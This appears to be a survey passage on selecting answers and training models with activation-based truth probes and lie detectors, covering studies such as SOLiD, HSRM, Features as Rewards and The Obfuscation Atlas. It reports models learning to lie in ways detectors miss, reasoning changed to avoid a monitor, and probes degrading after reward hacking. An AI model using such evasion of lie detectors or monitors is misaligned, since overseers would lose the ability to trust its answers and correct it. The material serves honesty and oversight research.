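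These gains came from a probe trained on correct labels for the same kind of question. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one task and tested them on another, the probes rarely beat a score based on the model's output probabilities. A developer without correct labels for the questions that matter should expect a smaller improvement.

### Right answers that the model almost never gives

A probe can't select an answer the model never produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) measured how often this happens by sampling 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such facts are hard to guess and usually have one answer. If the correct answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it.

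They trained linear probes on other questions, mostly ones the models could answer. They paired a correct answer, usually the model's default, with a wrong answer to the same question. The probe therefore had to learn to tell the two apart, as it must when selecting an answer.

For each question, they calculated the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scored higher:

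K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a developer who rejected answers below 0.5 would have rejected every candidate.

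Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's average K was 40% higher than that of the best method based on outputs. The advantage varied from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. Selection improved accuracy much less:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default answer | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
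| Highest truth score | 23.7% |
| Highest truth score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect selection from the samples | 44.3% |

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once it was added. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Better candidate answers might therefore help a developer more than a better probe would. The developer could collect them from other models or from the few overseers who disagree with the rest.

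Gemma-2-9B had the largest advantage in K but gained only one percentage point from selection. K increases with each pair that the probe ranks correctly, whereas selection succeeds only if a correct answer outscores every incorrect one. If a correct answer outscores 99 of 100 wrong answers, K is 0.99, but the developer still selects the remaining wrong answer.

The selection results also omit P(True), the model's own probability that an answer is true, which was the best output-based method for ranking. Some of the gain from 21.2% to 23.7% may therefore be possible without reading activations. Villuri and colleagues raise a broader concern about studies in which models write their own answers. They found that crude automatic labels of correctness could make a probe appear successful even on new kinds of problem.

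### Selection in mathematics

Later experiments have mostly used mathematics, where researchers can check final answers automatically. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored each solution using the activations the model produced while writing it, and found that these activations linearly represent whether the reasoning is correct.

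Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, read activations only at the end of each reasoning step. They passed these through a small network with about 2 million parameters, which gives the whole solution one score s. For every correct solution i and incorrect solution j to the same problem, training minimises

log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that the preferred solution is the one with the correct final answer instead of the one an overseer liked. The loss doesn't compare correct solutions with one another. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

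Li and Zhu then chose the best of eight solutions to each test problem. The table compares their method with EORM, a network that reads the written solution instead of the activations.

| Problems and model | HSRM | EORM | At least one of the eight is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3% | 85.2% | 96.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 87.1% |
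| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 26.5% | 61.4% |

On the competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B produced a correct solution that HSRM failed to choose about 30% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter network that reads the text did better than HSRM on the hardest problems, so the main advantage of reading activations there was that it took less compute.

Reasoning models' answers can be ranked more accurately using only the activations from after the reasoning ends. When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length before answering, HSRM's AUROC within each problem was 0.884 with these activations, compared with 0.672 with activations from the whole response. Li and Zhu suggest that a model may temporarily represent a wrong idea that it later corrects. The better ranking barely improved the accuracy of the final choices, which rose from 86.3% to 87.0%.

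In a test that resembles training on trusted examples, they trained HSRM only on school mathematics and used it to select solutions to olympiad problems. It outperformed EORM with all four Qwen3 models and came close to the 7-billion-parameter network. But all the methods often missed a correct solution when one was available. The training labels were also correct, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they were systematically wrong.

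### Why more candidates can make selection worse

Choosing the answer with the highest score favors correct answers, but it also favors answers that the classifier overrates. Suppose a classifier gives a very high score to 90% of correct answers and 2% of false ones. Each question has one correct candidate, the rest are different false answers, and the developer breaks ties for the highest score at random.

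| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one false answer gets a very high score | Chance of selecting the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 94% |
| 10 | 17% | 83% |
| 100 | 86% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 4.5% |

Every row uses the same classifier, with an AUROC of 0.94. With 100 candidates, about two false answers get a very high score on average, so the correct answer usually has to outscore them to be selected. In practice, a larger sample is also more likely to include the correct answer, so accuracy may rise at first and then fall as the sample grows.

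The first row of Orgad and colleagues' results shows this problem in a real model. On questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually answered correctly, the most frequent answer was right 99% of the time, but the answer with the highest truth score was right only 89% of the time. On about one in ten of these questions, a wrong answer that the model gave only occasionally outscored all the right ones. Choosing by the highest score alone ignores that most of the other answers agreed.

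A developer could limit the number of candidates or require a high score from each of two classifiers. If the classifiers' errors were independent, only 0.04% of false answers would pass both, and the chance that at least one of 99 false answers would pass would fall from 86% to about 4%. The correct answer would pass both 81% of the time. But classifiers trained on similar examples may overrate the same answers.

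### Penalising a known error

Selecting answers by an overseer's reward has the same weakness, as Shapira and colleagues found with sycophancy. If developers know which error to expect, they can train a probe to detect it and subtract the probe's score from the reward.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried this with

R̂ = R − λS

where R is the original reward, S is a sycophancy score and λ sets the size of the penalty. S comes from a linear probe on the activations of the reward model, not those of the model that writes the answers. It is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others. The researchers chose λ so that, across several responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied about 75% as much as the reward.

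Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the reward and 3 for the sycophancy score, so λ is 0.25. A flattering response with a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 4 gets 2.0 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. A more candid response with a reward of 1.4 and a sycophancy score of −2 gets 1.4 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.9, so the developer selects the candid one.

The probe needed only about 400 examples, but their design mattered. In an early set about matters of opinion, every response that agreed with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained on that set alone penalised all agreement, even with true statements. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added film reviews with clear sentiment and labelled a response sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong. The final probe was 94% accurate on held-out examples.

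They tested the penalty on feedback about 300 poems, selecting from up to 32 responses by the chatbot OpenChat-3.5. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback was more positive with each stated opinion than with none. Starling-LM, a different chatbot, gave more positive feedback 70% of the time when the user said they liked the poem and 7% of the time when they said they disliked it, a gap of 63 percentage points. A model whose feedback didn't depend on the user's opinion would have no gap.

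Selecting from more responses with UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, widened the gap without the penalty and narrowed it with the penalty. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the gap even without a penalty, and adding one reduced it further. The probe's training examples included feedback on other poems, so this was not a hard test of transfer. The experiment also measured tone instead of correctness and didn't test whether the penalty made the feedback less useful.

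This kind of penalty requires developers to know about the overseer's error and produce labelled examples of it. Adding a truth score could in principle correct errors that nobody has identified, but only if the classifier doesn't share them.

### Scoring answers without reading activations

Another way to get a second opinion is peer prediction, which compares answers from several models. Qiu and colleagues call these models participants and use a separate, often much smaller model, the expert, to predict their answers. An answer scores well if reading it helps the expert predict what the other participants wrote. For participant s, the score adds up

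log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ)

over the participants' answers Aₜ and over any additional experts. P is the probability that the expert assigns to an answer, with or without having read Aₛ. If reading an answer raises the probability of another participant's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, it earns log 2.5, or 0.92. If reading it lowers that probability to 0.1, it loses 0.69.

The idea is that someone who can solve a difficult problem can often also guess where others will go wrong, while someone who can't solve it can do little to predict a better-informed answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely, none gains by being the only one to lie. They also prove that this holds approximately for large, varied groups with different beliefs.

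They also used the scores for training. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

Unlike a truth classifier, peer prediction needs no correct labels and works on models whose activations a developer can't access. But it was unreliable at identifying correct answers. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so with the larger expert, higher-scoring answers were less likely to be correct. Performance also varied by subject. The correlation between topics' average scores and average accuracy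 was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where common misconceptions are likely to matter most.

The method can also fail when many participants are wrong in the same way. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Participants that honestly share a misconception could cause a similar problem, because an answer that repeats the misconception would help the expert predict the other participants' answers. The proofs don't rule this out, because they concern whether participants report what they believe, not whether those beliefs are correct.

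## Using lie detectors to label training data

Selecting answers by truth score leaves the model unchanged, so a developer has to sample and score several answers to every new question. The developer could instead use the scores during training to decide which answers to reward. The model might then learn to answer truthfully by itself, or to give false answers that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that either can happen.

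### Flagging responses for review

Their procedure, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), assumes two kinds of overseer. Cheap overseers usually prefer a lie to the truth if nothing alerts them to it. Reliable reviewers prefer the truth, but they cost too much to check every response. SOLiD has four steps:

1. Reliable reviewers label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer fits a probe to the model's activations on those responses and chooses a threshold.
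3. The probe scores all the remaining responses. Those above the threshold go to a reliable reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap overseer.
4. The developer combines the judgments into preferences between pairs of responses and trains the model on them.

Giving ordinary overseers an alarm that tells them when to look more carefully would amount to the same thing.

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples. In one, the prompt describes an app that recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One response admits the fault, and the other denies any incident. A response counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the prompt. Because the model has just read the facts, such a response is much more likely to be a lie than a mistake.

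The detector was a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 5% of the examples were set aside for it. Its AUROC was 0.993. It caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 91% at 1%, and more than 99% only when it also flagged over 10% of honest responses.

### Turning flags into preferences

The experiment simulated both kinds of overseer with fixed rewards of 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it flags. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the overseers prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. A detected lie earns 2 less than the truth, so they prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%. Cundy and Gleave's paper gives 5% for the detected lie, but that would require a gap of about 3.

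The average over all lies depends on the detector's true positive rate:

| True positive rate | Comparisons that the lie wins | Average reward for a lie (the truth earns 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 2.00 |
| 57% | 38% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 24% | −0.40 |
| 95% | 15% | −0.85 |

A detector that catches only 57% of lies is enough to make telling the truth earn more reward on average than lying. A model that couldn't predict which of its lies would go undetected would therefore do best by being honest. But undetected lies still earn the highest reward, so whether the model becomes honest depends on whether training can find them.

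### Two ways to train on the preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It treats

k × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

as the reward for a response y. Here π(y) is the probability of the response under the model in training, π₀(y) is its probability under a fixed reference model, and k is a constant. DPO adjusts the model so that these rewards match the overseers' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula, which generally makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. All the responses exist before training starts, and the model writes none of its own.

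Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, so the model writes its own responses, and a reward model fitted to the labelled pairs scores them. In this experiment the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. GRPO adjusts each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a group of four had rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average would be 1 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the adjusted scores would be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If a lie gets an above-average reward, training therefore makes the model more likely to write similar lies.

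GRPO also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so training maximises

R − k × KL

where R is the reward and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the model's own responses. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The ideal result follows the RLHF formula of Shapira and colleagues, with β equal to 1/k.

Suppose the reference model lies 10% of the time, and the reward is 2 for a lie and 1 for the truth. With a penalty strength of k = 1, the trained model would lie 23% of the time. With k = 0.5 it would lie 45% of the time, and with k = 0.1 almost always. So a strong penalty can keep a model mostly honest even when the reward favours lying, if the reference model is honest.

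### When training produced honesty

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%, and the trained models then gave deceptive responses more than 85% of the time. A model trained using a detector with a 95% true positive rate lied in 8% of responses, while one trained using a detector with a 57% rate lied in 93%, even though lies lost most of the comparisons in its training data. The original Llama model lied in about 22% of responses, partly because some prompts pushed it to lie.

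DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic true positive rates, and the deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. One DPO model, trained with an 82% detector, was deceptive in 15% of its responses. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between DPO and GRPO to exploration. GRPO gives a model feedback on many of its own responses to each prompt, while DPO uses only one fixed pair.

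The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a true positive rate of about 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of responses, and deception fell towards zero as the penalty increased. With a true positive rate of about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

One reason is that a better detector leaves fewer examples that could teach the reward model to favour undetected lies. Across the 58,500 preference pairs, a detector that catches 57% of lies misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95% misses about 2,900. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this fully explains such a sharp change. When they imitated a more capable reward model by giving it the exact rewards, the trained models lied more at a given true positive rate. Better reward models could therefore undo some of the benefit of better detectors.

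A developer can look for signs of evasion after training. Many responses from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold used in training but well above honest responses. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90%, training on fixed responses, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

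### The cost of the reviews

The procedure saves money only if it needs far fewer reliable reviews than checking everything. Let f be the share of responses that are lies, n the number of responses, and d the number of lies needed to fit the detector. Cundy and Gleave calculate the number of reliable reviews as

d / f + n × (TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The term d / f is the cost of finding enough lies by checking responses at random, and the rest is the cost of reviewing everything the detector flags. For 120,000 responses:

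| Share of lies | Lies used to fit the detector | TPR and FPR | Reviews to fit it | Reviews of flagged responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 80%, 1% | 6,000 | 48,600 | 54,600 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 80%, 1% | 30,000 | 10,680 | 40,680 |
| 10% | 300 | 80%, 5% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 |

When lies are rare, most of the cost of a good detector comes from finding examples of lies to train it on. Training a cruder detector on a tenth as many lies cuts the total cost by more than half, even with the extra false positives.

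Spending the same 18,000 reviews on random checks would catch 15% of lies, so the average lie would earn 0.15 × (−1) + 0.85 × 2 = 1.55, more than the truth. (The paper prints 1.475, which leads to the same conclusion.) When the detector chooses what to review, the average lie earns −0.4. However, the cheapest settings are also close to the most dangerous ones, because a true positive rate of 80% is only slightly above the level at which GRPO began to produce mostly deceptive models.

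A variant called SOLiD-Defer goes further and rejects every flagged response without any review. An honest response that the detector flags then also earns −1, which changes two of the four possible comparisons:

| Honest response | Lie | Lie preferred under SOLiD | Lie preferred under SOLiD-Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Flagged | 12% | 12% |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 73% | 73% |
| Flagged | Flagged | 12% | 50% |
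| Flagged | Not flagged | 73% | 95% |

This would save 48,600 reviews in the 50% row of the cost table. The two procedures differ only when the detector flags honest responses, so SOLiD-Defer should work about as well if false positives are rare. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests, it worked about as well up to a true positive rate of about 90%. Above that, false positives became common and deception rose again.

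### Larger models

Using larger models could help or hurt, because their activations separate lies from honest responses more clearly, but larger reward models also learn the cheap overseers' preferences more accurately. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used CISPO, a variant of GRPO, and continually adjusted k to hold the KL divergence near 0.15, so that models of every size could move about equally far from their starting point.

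They measured undetected deception, the share of all responses that were deceptive and that the detector missed at one fixed, strict threshold. When the detector's true positive rate during labelling was 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. This decline with model size held up well for Llama at true positive rates of 80% and above. For Qwen, it was clear at 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below.

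Larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly when the true positive rate was 80% or lower. The improvement came partly from the reference models, which were more honest at larger sizes before reinforcement learning. In a statistical analysis, the reference model's deception and the reward model's preference for undetected lies had similar effects on the final result in twelve of fourteen sets of experiments. This analysis is only suggestive because model size could influence all three quantities.

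Even 14% is about one response in seven, and the researchers trained few models at the largest size. Some of those responses may not strictly be lies, because the judge, GPT-4o, also counted a response as deceptive if it left out important details. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

SOLiD-Defer worked about as well as the full procedure here, with roughly 10–20% undetected deception once the true positive rate reached 90%. It still worked when a detector from another dataset flagged as many as half the honest responses. That conflicts with Cundy and Gleave's preliminary result, and Hollinsworth and colleagues themselves warn in a June 2026 summary that the two procedures perform similarly only when false positives are rare. A developer who plans to do without reviewers should therefore check the false positive rate first.

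### Detectors fitted to other data

In those main experiments, the detector learned from examples of the same kind as the ones it later labelled. A developer whose overseers are systematically wrong may have no such examples and may need to fit the detector to easier ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two substitutes. One was MASK, the set of role-based lies that Wang and colleagues also used. The other was 612 simple true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark, which are close to a set of trusted examples.

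The models trained with these detectors had about as little undetected deception as before, but the detectors flagged many more honest responses. The table uses a true positive rate of 90%. The last column assumes that there are 1,000 lies in addition to the 100,000 honest responses, so the detector flags 900 of the lies.

| Model and source of the detector | False positive rate | Unnecessary reviews per 100,000 honest responses | Reviews that find a lie |
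|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same data | 0.3% | 300 | 75% |
| Llama, MASK | 3.7% | 3,700 | 20% |
| Llama, simple statements | 14% | 14,000 | 6% |
| Qwen, same data | 1.9% | 1,900 | 32% |
| Qwen, MASK | 43–67% | 43,000–67,000 | 1–2% |

With the worst Qwen detector, a developer would have to review two-thirds of all responses. The Llama results are more encouraging. A detector trained only on simple facts still identified lies in long, realistic conversations, and it would require reviewing 14,000 of every 100,000 honest responses.

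Which model wrote the responses also matters. DolusChat's responses came from leading commercial models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted the detector to those responses but applied it to ones written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector flagged more than half of the honest responses at high true positive rates. Fitting it to the Llama model's own responses greatly reduced the problem. They conclude that matching the detector's examples to the training data matters more than any other choice.

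These results all come from lies that contradict the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading only the text could easily spot such lies and would do better than a probe. The experiments therefore show how models respond when a detector influences their training labels, but they don't show that the detector has to read activations.

They also assume that the reliable reviewers don't share the cheap overseers' misconceptions. SOLiD-Defer needs no reviewers once the developer has trained the detector, but it would repeat any errors the detector learned from its training labels.

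### Probe scores as rewards

SOLiD uses the detector only to label data. A more direct approach is to score the model's responses with a probe throughout reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting models' internals. They targeted hallucinations (false claims that a model makes with no evident basis) in long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT.

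They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims using web searches, then fitted four probes to its verdicts. The method works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer.
2. Another estimates the probability that each claim is false. On held-out examples, its AUROC was 0.94.
3. If the probability is high, the model has to decide whether to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
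4. The remaining two probes score the result, one for withdrawals and one for corrections.
5. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic, so a response that fails on any of the three earns little.

To make evasion harder, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, so changes in how the model being trained represents its claims can't affect the reward.

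The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided, while 35 came from inserting withdrawals and corrections, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 from the withdrawals and corrections themselves. The system also used the probes to choose each correction from 32 generated candidates. Most of the improvement therefore requires the probes to keep running after training.

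The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search, the grader they imitated. When Prasad and colleagues generated 256 candidate corrections with the untrained model, selecting by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting by Gemma's grades.

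This is good evidence that a probe can cheaply reproduce an expensive overseer's judgments. It is weaker evidence that a probe can correct an overseer, because the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemini also graded the final results. If Gemini consistently made the same mistake about a topic, the probes could learn it and the evaluation wouldn't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces that risk.

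Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes. The probes ranked corrections equally well using the trained model's activations, so they could still serve as monitors. The researchers think the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probes, but they accept that longer training might change this.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

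Goodfire wants to use such methods widely. In *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI* (2026), its co-founder Thomas McGrath compares current training to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror, and says the company is developing interpretability tools to steer training directly. Critics called this "the most forbidden technique", a phrase that *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) traces to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Their objection, according to *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), is that training against any method of reading a model eventually degrades that method.

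The strongest argument against using lie detectors in training is that developers should keep one detector in reserve. If they train only on a model's answers, they can still check its written reasoning and its activations for signs that the good answers are a pretence. If they also train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they can't tell whether the model has improved or the detector has stopped working. A commenter who makes this argument under *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) adds that developers tend to assume a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise. Cundy and Gleave cite a precedent from OpenAI, where researchers penalised written reasoning that revealed plans to cheat, and the model's reasoning changed to avoid the monitor.

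The post also gives several arguments for allowing this research. All training rewards an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and nobody objects to using a model's answers as that proxy. Activations may contain information that answers don't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was testing it. Training against one probe might leave other probes and other interpretability techniques intact. Finally, the post argues that forbidding the research would protect a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, because no lie detector is reliable enough to certify a model as honest.

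Evidence on how much damage training does is limited. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews it and draws heavily on *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues. They proved that standard reinforcement learning doesn't directly push a model to produce the same response with different activations, because the probe's score affects only how likely the response becomes. Training can still favour responses that the probe misjudges, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. But all four models in the Taufeeque study became honest, and passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat, when the detector penalty and the KL penalty were both large enough.

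Keeping a lie detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterwards. In the same study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models in a programming environment that rewarded cheating, without using any probe in the reward. The AUROC of general deception probes still fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models also became more likely to say that this kind of cheating was acceptable, which suggests that they no longer represented it as dishonest. A new probe fitted to examples of the cheating detected it perfectly, but a developer would need to know about the cheating to label those examples.

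Researchers also disagree about refitting the probe during training to keep up with changes in the model. *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* describes this as more dangerous than using a fixed probe, because continued training pressure could produce a model whose activations no probe can read. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, refitting made little difference to how honest the models became, so it may bring little benefit for that risk.

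The participants also disagree on how soon leading developers might adopt these methods. *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* says it would be very surprising to see them in frontier training in the near future, because they would complicate an expensive and delicate process. A commenter replied that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. FAR.AI, the research organisation where Cundy and Gleave work, says in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that lie detectors that withstood training could help to make models honest, but that "the research is not there yet".

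*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* proposes that developers may train on a signal if they keep other measures for validation whose errors are unrelated to the signal's. Both sides can accept this rule, but it is hard to know whether the errors are unrelated. Two probes fitted to different examples may still fail on the same lies, and developers can find out only by testing both probes on lies already identified.
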